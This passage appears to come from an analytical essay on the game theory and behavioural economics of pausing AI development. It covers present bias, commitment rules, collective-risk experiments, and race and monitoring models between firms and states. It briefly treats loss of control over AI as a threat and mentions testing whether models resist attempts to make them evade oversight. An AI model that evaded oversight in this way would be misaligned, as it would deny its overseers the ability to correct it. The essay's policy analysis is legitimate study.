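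When the whole loss from a restriction is immediate, a present-biased government accepts it only if the discounted benefit is at least 1/β times the loss, or 1.43 times when β is 0.7. Spreading the loss over time lowers this threshold, but only if the government decides once. Under the break-even rule, losing 2 percent of welfare for five years was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.51 percentage points. If a government with a β of 0.7 approves all five years in a single vote, only the first year's loss is immediate, and the required reduction rises to about 0.56 points. If it has to vote again every year, each year's loss is immediate at the time of the vote, and the required reduction is about 0.73 points.

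These figures depend on an invented β, and nobody has measured one for a government's AI policy. But the formula can naturally describe whole societies too. Laibson took it from a 1968 model by the economists Phelps and Pollak, in which each generation cares more about itself than about its descendants. Each generation would then prefer the next one to begin the sacrifice, even if no individual is impatient about their own life.

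### Foreseeing the temptation

How much harm present bias does depends on whether people foresee it. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has four Saturdays to write a report and must miss that day's film to do it. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. β is one half, and there is no other discounting. A person without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses only the worst film.

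Suppose someone must miss one of four Saturday films to write a report, and they count future losses at half their value. A naive person expects to have more self-control in future. On the first Saturday, they put off the report because missing a film worth 3 today seems worse than missing one worth 5 next week, which counts as only 2.5. They delay again on the next two Saturdays and end up missing the best film, worth 13. A sophisticated person predicts these delays. On the second Saturday, they know that waiting would mean missing the film worth 13, which counts as 6.5, so they write the report and miss the film worth 5.

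A restriction on AI fits this pattern if its cost rises as the economy depends more on the technology. Ministers who sincerely intend to act next year can keep postponing until action is most expensive, because they have no deadline.

Foresight can also make things worse when the rewards are immediate, as they are for launching a powerful AI system but not for restricting one. O'Donoghue and Rabin give their film-goer a ticket for just one of the four films, which are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 on successive Saturdays. A patient person waits for the film worth 13, and a naive one gives in on the third Saturday and sees the film worth 8. The sophisticated person, who also counts later films at half their value, goes on the first Saturday and sees the worst film. They know they would give in on the third Saturday, so they would go on the second, since 5 is more than half of 8. Knowing that, they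 go on the first, since 3 is more than half of 5.

A company or government that expects its successors to launch too early has less reason to delay its own launch. Convincing policymakers that all limits on AI will collapse might therefore make those limits more likely to collapse.

### Promises that are best broken later

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that governments can abandon good plans even when they are not impatient. In one example, it would be better if nobody lived on a flood plain, so the government would like people to believe that it will never build dams there. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be the best policy. So they build there, and the government then builds the dams. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best beforehand but stops being the best choice once people have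 acted on their expectations. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem is "not due to myopia", because the government takes the whole future into account each time it decides.

Data centres could create the same problem as the houses. Suppose a limit on training compute prevents harm worth 10. If developers expect the limit to last, they build few data centres, the limit costs 6, and the government keeps it. If they expect the government to drop the limit, they build many. Leaving so many chips underused would cost 12, so the government drops it. Either expectation is therefore self-fulfilling. The pressure to drop the limit would be weaker if developers could use the spare chips to serve customers.

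A law against building houses on the flood plain would solve the problem. The equivalent for AI is a limit on the growth of computing capacity, rather than on how developers use chips they already own. Limiting growth keeps developers from accumulating the unused chips that would later make lifting the limit so attractive.

Kydland and Prescott's other example is the patent. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if the government cancelled the inventor's monopoly, but inventors who expected this would invent less. A promise to lift a restriction has the same weakness. Developers might do expensive safety research because a regulator has promised to lift the restriction afterwards. Once the research is done, a cautious regulator may prefer to keep the restriction anyway. Developers who foresee this will do less of the research.

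### Whether a planner would postpone forever

A planner might also make the opposite mistake and never launch. One objection to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that its advice would be the same every year. The model counts only people alive at the time of the calculation, who always have about 40 years left on average. If waiting three years is best now, the objection goes, waiting three years will still be best next year, so the planner will keep postponing the launch.

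This objection doesn't hold for the model as Bostrom set it up, because safety research lowers the risk between one calculation and the next. In the example where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. A year later, the risk is 45 percent and the best delay is 8.4 years, so the launch date stays the same.

The objection is partly right about a population that keeps renewing itself. People alive today will get older and want an earlier launch, but a planner who recalculates each year also counts the children born since. Suppose that 1 percent of people die each year, and that the rate among those now alive will reach 1.5 percent in about 14 years. By Bostrom's formula, they would want to launch at about that time. A planner who always counts the current population, whose death rate stays at 1 percent, would still launch, but three or four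 years later, after about 17 years.

A planner will postpone a launch forever if the risk stops falling but the planner keeps expecting progress. Someone who estimates the risk at 50 percent every year, and each time predicts that research will start cutting it by a tenth annually, will always want to wait another nine years. The mistake is in the forecast, not the model. If the planner concluded that research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, an immediate launch would be better under the model.

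Present bias could have the same effect as a bad forecast. If a launch caused disruption worth 6 in its first year and brought benefits worth 10 ten years later, the government with a β of 0.7 would prefer every year to put off the launch until the next.

### Paying together to avoid a loss

Restricting AI usually requires several parties to make a sacrifice at once. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment that modeled this kind of problem as a game. Players in groups of six started with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they lost all of it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game.

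When all six players pay €2 a round, each keeps €20 for certain. When nobody pays, each keeps an average of €4 if the risk of loss is 90 percent, €20 if it is 50 percent and €36 if it is 10 percent. Avoiding the loss was therefore clearly worth the money only at 90 percent. Five of ten groups reached the target at that risk, compared with one of ten at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. The players responded sensibly to the size of the risk, but half the groups failed even when success was in everyone's interest.

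In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) varied when the reward came and who received it. Each player had €40 to spend and could secure another €45 if the group's contributions reached €120. Some would receive the €45 a day later and others seven weeks later. For the rest, the experimenters would spend it on planting oak trees, which would help the climate decades later.

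When the reward in a climate game was delayed by one day, 70 percent of groups reached the target (Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, 2020, *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*). When the reward was the planting of oak trees, none of 11 groups reached it, although one collected €116 (Jacquet, 2013, *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*). A seven-week delay reduced success less than the oak trees did.

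The benefits of the oak trees came late and went to other people, so the result reflects both impatience and selfishness. The seven-week delay is the closer comparison to restricting AI if people expect to lose control within a few years, because those making the sacrifice would be among the people it protects. The oak trees are the closer comparison if people expect to lose control several generations from now.

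Hurlstone, Price and colleagues reran the game with 30 groups in Australia. Before rounds 1, 4 and 7, ten groups read short texts about the certainty of death, the powerlessness of future generations and the sacrifices of soldiers in the Second World War. These appeals restored cooperation even though the reward again went to planting trees. But the players read them immediately before deciding, within a single game, so the experiment can't show whether such appeals would sustain a sacrifice for years. Jochem Marotzke, one of Jacquet's co-authors, thought people would need a material reward sooner. In *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), he suggested exports of climate-friendly technology as such a reward. For AI, a similar reward might come from safety research that also makes current products more reliable.

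### Letting a majority decide

In another game, the players could only help people who came after them. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, gave groups of five a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups got nothing.

Although 68 percent of players took no more than their fair share of 10, only 4 of the 18 pools that were due to pass to a second group survived the first. By the fourth group, every pool was empty. When Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote on how much to take and gave every member the median amount, all 20 pools survived every group.

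Much of the difference is simple arithmetic. Suppose every player takes either 10 or 20, and 68 percent choose 10. Without a vote, the pool refills only if all five players choose 10, which happens about 15 percent of the time. With a vote, three are enough, and the chance rises to 81 percent. People also became more generous, presumably because they no longer feared that others would take advantage of them. The share who chose 10 or less rose to 88 percent, which in this simplified version raises the chance that the pool refills to almost 99 percent.

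The vote worked only when it bound everyone. In another version, three players followed the median of their own votes and the other two took as much as they wanted. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate longer games, in which 1.5 percent of pools survived 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound all five players. A pledge by most AI developers resembles the partial vote if the remaining developers can cause the disaster on their own.

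### A danger at an unknown point

Groups in Milinski's game knew exactly how much they had to pay, but nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of AI. In a 2012 experiment, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showed that cooperation collapsed when players didn't know the threshold for catastrophe. Most groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe, even if they were unsure how large the damage would be.

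Barrett and Dannenberg later varied the amount of uncertainty, in an experiment that Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Players in groups of ten could buy chips towards a common total. The first ten chips cost a player €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost €15.

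If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 payment, so a €1 chip is a bad purchase. It is worth €2 to the group as a whole. If the range is narrower, each chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by more.

| Where the threshold might be | Buyer's own gain from one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
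|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | none |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | none |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | none |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40 percent |
| exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches it | 80 percent |

*Success rates from Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. The gains are approximate arithmetic from its rules, for a group whose total is already within the range.*

Groups succeeded only where the buyer's own gain exceeded the €1 price, although a single decision-maker acting for all ten players would buy the chips even with the widest range. Uncertainty about the danger therefore weakens voluntary restraint much more than it weakens the case for restraint.

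An early warning might narrow the range of possible thresholds in time to act. In an experiment, Hurlstone, White and Newell at first told groups of six only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was within 30 percent of $120, and others that it was within 10 percent. Only the more precise warning increased cooperation, and it did not reliably prevent catastrophe. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are far less precise than the warnings in the experiment.

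Actual damage may not change people's behaviour either. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* describes a later version of the climate game, by Milinski and Stefania Innocenti, in which repeated losses did not reliably lead groups to cooperate more.

### What voters reward

Elected governments also have to consider which spending wins votes. In a 2009 study, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US spending on natural disasters with the results of presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage, so politicians were neglecting a good investment because it won them no votes.

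This is some of the most direct evidence that democracies undervalue prevention, because it comes from actual spending and election results. It is still only a correlation, and it concerns floods and storms, which are familiar events that most voters expect to survive. Voters who fear AI for other reasons, such as losing their jobs, might reward a restriction whether or not it prevents a loss of control. A politician who neglects flood defences can also win votes later by helping the victims. After a permanent loss of control, there might be no relief to offer or election to win. That would remove the political reward for relief without creating one for prevention.

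### From games to governments

The laboratory games differ from AI policy in obvious ways. Most players were students who risked the price of a few meals, decided anonymously and could not punish anyone. Governments have experts, treaties and years to negotiate, but they also face lobbying and much larger costs, and unlike the players, they can't know the rules in advance.

The number of groups was also small. Seven successes in ten groups are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Milinski's game doesn't show that the world has an even chance of agreeing to a limit on AI. Differences between versions of the same game are better evidence, especially where arithmetic explains them. One player's small contribution does little to prevent a disaster at an unknown point, even when the players are countries with billions of dollars at stake.

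Some experiments have tried to make the game more realistic. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players elected someone to decide for their group. They tended to prefer selfish representatives, who left others to contribute, and fairer players made up most of the shortfall. A negotiator who answers to voters at home may therefore be less generous than an ordinary player. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found better results when players could share their feelings and expectations. This encouraged people who were already willing to contribute, but did not change how free riders behaved.

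### Rules that could survive temptation

A government that expects to be tempted to lift a limit can make lifting it harder. Laibson's savers protect their savings plans in a similar way, by holding assets that they can't sell immediately, such as pensions and houses. By Laibson's count, such assets made up over two thirds of what US households owned at the end of 1994. A law could make any decision to lift a limit take effect only after a year, while letting a decision to tighten it take effect at once. In the example with a β of 0.7, a government deciding about next year's limit would again compare a cost of 4.1 with a benefit of 5.0, and would keep the limit.

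Laibson also explains why stricter commitments tend to fail. Someone could sign a contract that forces them to save later, but they can renegotiate it when the time comes, and US courts generally won't enforce its penalties. A parliament has even more freedom, because it can repeal the notice period together with the limit. The notice period may withstand a brief temptation, but probably not a lasting majority against the limit. An international treaty would be harder to undo, though governments can withdraw from treaties too.

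A binding rule also prevents people from cancelling a restriction that turns out to be useless. Suppose research might show, before the restriction in the first example begins, that it won't help. If the research doesn't show this, the restriction is worth 7.4 − 6, or 1.4, without present bias. If it does, a government that can't cancel the restriction loses 6. Only if the chance of such a finding is below about 19 percent is an irrevocable commitment better than leaving the decision to a government that would drop the restriction anyway.

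A rule can avoid this problem if it specifies in advance how the limit will respond to evidence. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* says that a rule may require the same action in all circumstances or different actions in different circumstances. An automatic trigger for AI could, for example, halve the permitted growth of research compute once AI systems complete a certain share of a company's research without close supervision. Governments could agree to the trigger while the sacrifice was still in the future, so present bias would not lead them to reject it. Someone other than the company would need to measure the share, since the company would have a reason to exaggerate how closely people supervise the work.

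A trigger could also give developers a known threshold to stay below, even though the real danger point is unknown. For the trigger to work as it did in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, crossing it would have to bring a large and certain penalty, such as losing access to chips. Without a penalty, an agreed trigger is only a pledge. In the threshold experiments that Hurlstone, White and Newell review, players facing an uncertain threshold pledged less than they had proposed for the group, then contributed less than they had pledged.

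It may help to begin with a limit that most parties can easily accept, though such a limit may be too weak to make anyone safer. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) models groups in which every additional free rider raises both the danger and the cost of cooperating. Universal free riding is always a stable outcome in the model, but groups that start with enough cooperation, at a low enough cost, can avoid it. This result follows from the feedback that the model assumes.

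Stating the condition for ending a restriction makes the restriction easier to accept and reduces the fear that it will become permanent. Developers must be able to meet the condition, and outsiders must be able to check it. "When AI is safe" meets neither requirement. A test of whether a model resists particular attempts to make it evade oversight would be more usable, though passing it would not show that the model was safe in other respects. The regulator could make the promise credible by publishing the test before developers begin the work and letting an independent body judge the result.

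A fixed expiry date gives developers better protection against a regulator who refuses to lift a limit. But each renewal then needs a new vote, and because the limit's drawbacks are immediate, a present-biased government may let it lapse even if it is worthwhile. A longer first term reduces this problem but keeps a mistaken limit in force for longer.

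## Restraint among rivals

A government or company that keeps its promise to slow down can end up worse off if its rivals carry on. It bears the losses from its own restraint, but everyone shares the resulting safety, including rivals that didn't slow down.

### A game for two developers

Suppose developers A and B can each race or hold back. If only one races, it gains an advantage worth 6 and the other loses 6. If both race, neither gets ahead. Racing also risks a disaster that would harm both, with an expected loss to each of 4 if one races and 6 if both do. The second racer adds less danger than the first because a single dangerous system is enough to cause the disaster.

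| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A −10, B 2 |
| A races | A 2, B −10 | A −6, B −6 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −6 by racing and −10 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get −6 each, although each would get 0 if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A alone stopped racing, it would lose 6 in position and gain 2 in safety, while B would gain 6 in position and 2 in safety.

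The game changes if the danger grows while the advantage from racing stays the same.

| Shared danger | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0 | 2 | −10 | −6 |
| Twice as large | 0 | −2 | −14 | −12 |
| Four times as large | 0 | −10 | −22 | −24 |

*Payoff to one developer. Illustrative arithmetic.*

When the danger is twice as large, each developer prefers to hold back if the other does, since holding back yields 0 and racing yields −2. But if one races, the other still does better by racing too. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and each developer's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. When the danger is four times as large, each developer does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

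Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the middle case a trust dilemma. They argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is one, because it could lead to war, an AI that nobody controls, or the breakdown of a country's own political system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. According to Katzke and Futerman, a "non-negligible" probability of such disasters is enough to make both countries prefer restraint. This condition seems too weak. In the table, the danger is worth 4, which is far from negligible, but each developer still races because the advantage is worth 6.

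*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race to build superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, or pause. In the model, each state pauses out of self-interest if a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the benefit of winning safely. The temptation to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain if the winner gains less, or if neither state is sure that anyone can build superintelligence.

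Unlike a game between equals, their model also allows for one-sided restraint. A leader that fears catastrophe may pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

States act on the danger they perceive, whatever its true size. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, government actions and opinion polls as evidence that perceived danger is rising, but concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. Polls are weak evidence of how states will act, because a few leaders would make the decision, and they may value winning more than the public does.

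### An early model of the race

Developers can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains one of the first formal models of this choice. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

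A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team wins with probability 1/n, and in that case the chance of disaster is now higher by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

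s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety, and a larger role for skill increases it.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

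*Chance of disaster, in percent, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2. The figures illustrate the assumptions.*

The race is more dangerous when everyone's capability is public. The leading team then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If the runner-up is 0.1 behind and e is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. Teams without this information can't tell when the race is this close.

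Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them. Their warning that knowing more about rivals can increase the danger depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. In their model, a team can learn how close a rival is, but it can't see that the rival has slowed down and slow down in response.

### Firms that can watch and respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other and can change speed at any time. Each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1.

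There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold. If the more capable firm is above it, both firms face a hazard rate that stays the same or rises with that firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because a model above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises. Suppose two firms are level and at the threshold, which rises at speed g. Each can race or pace itself by staying at the threshold. Racing adds 1 − g more capability a year than pacing. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster than if both pace, but only by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more growth, (1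 − g)α, because its rival's progress lowers its profit whether or not it races.

These two amounts divide the possible hazard rates into three regions.

| Hazard rate from racing | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; permanent pacing is impossible |
| Between the two amounts | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; always racing is not |

If the hazard rises with distance, the relevant figure is the constant rate that would make racing equally unattractive.

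In the lowest region, the firms earn more when both race than when both pace, despite the danger. Either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing forever, so no promise to pace will last. In the middle region, which resembles the trust dilemma in the two-player table, both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In the highest region, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

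Suppose α is 0.2 a year, β is 0.1, and the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. If safety advances at half of full speed, the two boundaries are 5 and 10 percent a year. At 90 percent of full speed, they fall to 1 and 2 percent. With a hazard rate of 7 percent, both racing and pacing would be possible in the slower case, but permanent racing would be ruled out in the faster one. Faster safety progress helps because firms give up less growth when they keep to the threshold.

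Racing can remain stable even when safety advances at almost full speed, if the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually with distance from the threshold. The firms then move away from the threshold so slowly that the hazard takes a long time to build up.

A patient firm also has more reason to pace when the hazard rises with distance, because the worst danger comes late in the race and the firm gives it more weight. A company under pressure to show quick profits may therefore race in conditions where a more patient one would pace. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect the boundaries.

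In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle region, a firm slightly ahead faces a rival that always races. The firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races immediately. It therefore races to avoid a loss of about 1.5 percent, although both firms would do better if both paced. In such a case, a credible sign that the other firm will slow down could change the outcome without any subsidy or penalty.

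Rivals who delay restraint may also lose the ability to sustain it. If capability is already far above the threshold, the firms race even in conditions where they could have paced from the start, because safety would take too long to catch up and their existing models would stay dangerous in the meantime.

These results assume firms care only about profit, and firms that also care about harm to other people would pace themselves more readily. But the model also assumes that no new competitors enter, that safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, and that both firms know exactly where the threshold is. Real developers don't know where it is, and cooperation collapsed in laboratory games when players didn't know where the danger began.

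### Hidden capabilities

Companies often use a new model internally before releasing it. To reflect this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a rival can see a new model. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead of 1 − g for each year it goes unnoticed. Its rival can start racing too once it sees the new model, but the lead is permanent.

In the example with boundaries of 5 and 10 percent, suppose firms discount profits at 15 percent a year. If the hazard rate is 5.5 percent, pacing lasts only if rivals discover secret progress within about a year. At 7 percent, discovery can take up to 4.7 years. Below 5 percent, pacing fails even if discovery is immediate. Above 10 percent, it lasts however long discovery takes, because racing is unprofitable even in secret.

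This supports the first part of Amodei's plan, in which outside evaluators work inside each company. If they report what a company has built but not released, the company gains a smaller lead by cheating. Firms that can respond to each other can use such information to enforce restraint, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* found that information about rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. If no one intends to slow down, publishing a company's capabilities could still lead companies in a close race to take more risks.

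In this model, as in Bostrom's model of a late pause, an unreleased system is harmless. If secret racing is dangerous from the start, a firm that understands the danger has somewhat less reason to cheat.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Countries can hide AI development better than companies can, and no higher authority governs them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the single-developer model of safety research and danger to two countries, one six months behind the other.

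The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. If a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap and copying closes a share δ of the gap each month, then the gap shrinks at a speed of a + δG once the leader halts. With constant a, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months. A follower that relied entirely on its own research and had been keeping pace would close a six-month gap in six months. A follower that copies slows down as it gets closer, because there is less left to copy. If it takes 12 months to close the same gap, this formula implies that copying supplied about 80 percent of its initial speed. Halfway there, it moves at about 60 percent of that speed, and near the end at only about 20 percent.

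The 12-month figure is the AI Futures Project's estimate for China, which the group puts 4 to 8 months behind. Gan inferred from these figures how much the follower copies. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share directly.

### An agreement with a clock

Suppose both countries agree to pause capability research for 36 months while they continue safety research. Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and divides a further 4 according to who controls advanced AI. Each country gets 2 of this unless only one advances, in which case that country gets all 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both advance. A country loses 0.8 by advancing and 0.2 by pausing.

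If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but monitoring can make restraint worthwhile. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If they don't, the country that advanced gets 3.2. Once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent, a secret advance yields on average no more than the 2.5 from complying.

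This is a low standard for safety, because at that level of monitoring a country that attempted a secret advance would still have a 68 percent chance of succeeding. The agreement depends on countries calculating that cheating isn't worth the risk, and it could fail if a leader misjudged the odds or wanted to gamble.

Monitoring costs more when there is less time to discover cheating. In Gan's example, adequate monitoring costs each country about 10.3 divided by the number of months available. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than a mutual race, so neither will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5. The agreement therefore requires at least 6.89 months between the start of a secret advance and the moment the follower catches up.

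That time gets shorter during the pause, even if both countries comply and the gap stays the same. Compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months and research capacity every year.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring | Payoff left from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
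| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

*Results from Gan's example. A mutual race is worth 1.0 to each country. The figures illustrate the assumptions.*

In the model, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If both countries also stopped adding research capacity, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months, so an agreement to freeze compute growth could last longer than one that only restricts how compute is used.

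| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring at half the price | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the price | never works |
| Verified safety research at the leader's level in both countries | 25.5 |
| Two months needed to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't copy | never works |

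With cheaper monitoring, the planned length of the pause sets the limit at month 31.8. A rival that began advancing in secret after that date could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable by lowering the chance of catastrophe during a compliant pause, which Gan represents by cutting the assumed 10 percent to 6.8 percent. Each country then gets 2.6 from cooperating, is willing to pay more for monitoring, and is less tempted to cheat. Inspectors also have to verify the safety research, but adding it is still worthwhile if the extra verification raises the price of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

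The last row of the table shows why agreements between near equals are harder. A follower with the leader's compute would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin. Its prospects would therefore depend more on verification technology than on the size of the visible lead.

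The dates depend on what counts as winning. Gan counts the follower as the winner once it passes the halted leader. But in the same scenario, if the leader waited out the full 36 months and then restarted, it would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top experts in every field. A secret advance by the follower would not be decisive if only that last milestone matters, but the concern is justified if a temporary lead is enough to disable a rival's programme.

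A greater danger can also make an agreement harder to enforce. The game assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a mutual race, but the scenario behind the catch-up times implies 80 percent. At 80 percent, a country that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The countries would therefore have no effective deterrent until 6.1 months of safety research had made a race survivable enough for the threat to work. The agreement would then hold only until month 10.4.

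Gan cites the Montreal Protocol and nuclear arms control as evidence that rivals can agree on terms they can check. In neither case did two years of ordinary commercial growth let a secret violator benefit so much sooner.

### Whether one-sided restraint hands over the lead

Opponents of a slowdown fear that slowing down without an agreement would let China overtake the United States. NIPP (2026), a US institute for national security policy, argues that China knows it is behind in AI models and hardware, so slowing everyone else down while speeding itself up is to "its net advantage". It also objects to treating AI like weapons that inspectors can count, since AI has uses throughout the economy. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes a similar objection to Amodei's proposal.

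Amodei shares the underlying concern. His company, Anthropic, argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and that their lead in compute is a major advantage. He thinks a coordinated slowdown could allow time for safety work without giving up the American lead.

The AI Futures Project argues that this might be possible because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy or steal. The United States could also speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. American companies can't yet reliably keep out government hackers, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might have the same system soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

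This answers the claim that every month of American restraint gives China a month's advantage, but it doesn't support a long one-sided halt. The project estimates that the United States would lose its lead after about a year of halting, though it could be closer to six months if Chinese progress depends less on copying than the project believes. The country could sustain a slowdown for longer. In Gan's scenario, a leader that spends about 1 percent of its compute on capability research can stay ahead because the follower's own research is so much weaker. But the gap eventually becomes so small that the leader would have almost no time to react.

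Slowing the follower would also help. Halving its copying rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3 months. Better security against theft might therefore help a restrained leader more than limits on its rival's chips, although Gan doesn't compare how difficult the two would be.

Staying ahead isn't enough to make people safe, because the follower can also cause a catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. How much a pause helps then depends on whether the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI.

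| Plan | The first to finish ends the danger | The danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80 | 99 |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29 | 94 |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7 | 79 |

*Chance of catastrophe anywhere, in percent, in Gan's scenario. The pauses include safety research. The scenario assumes a 75 percent risk from the leader alone at full speed.*

A one-sided pause by the leader achieves a great deal if the leader can end the danger. Otherwise, it leaves the world almost as unsafe as before, and even a two-year joint pause isn't enough unless the follower's safety research improves. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the risk after the leader's one-sided pause would fall from 94 to 62 percent. The United States might therefore gain from sharing some safety research with its rival.

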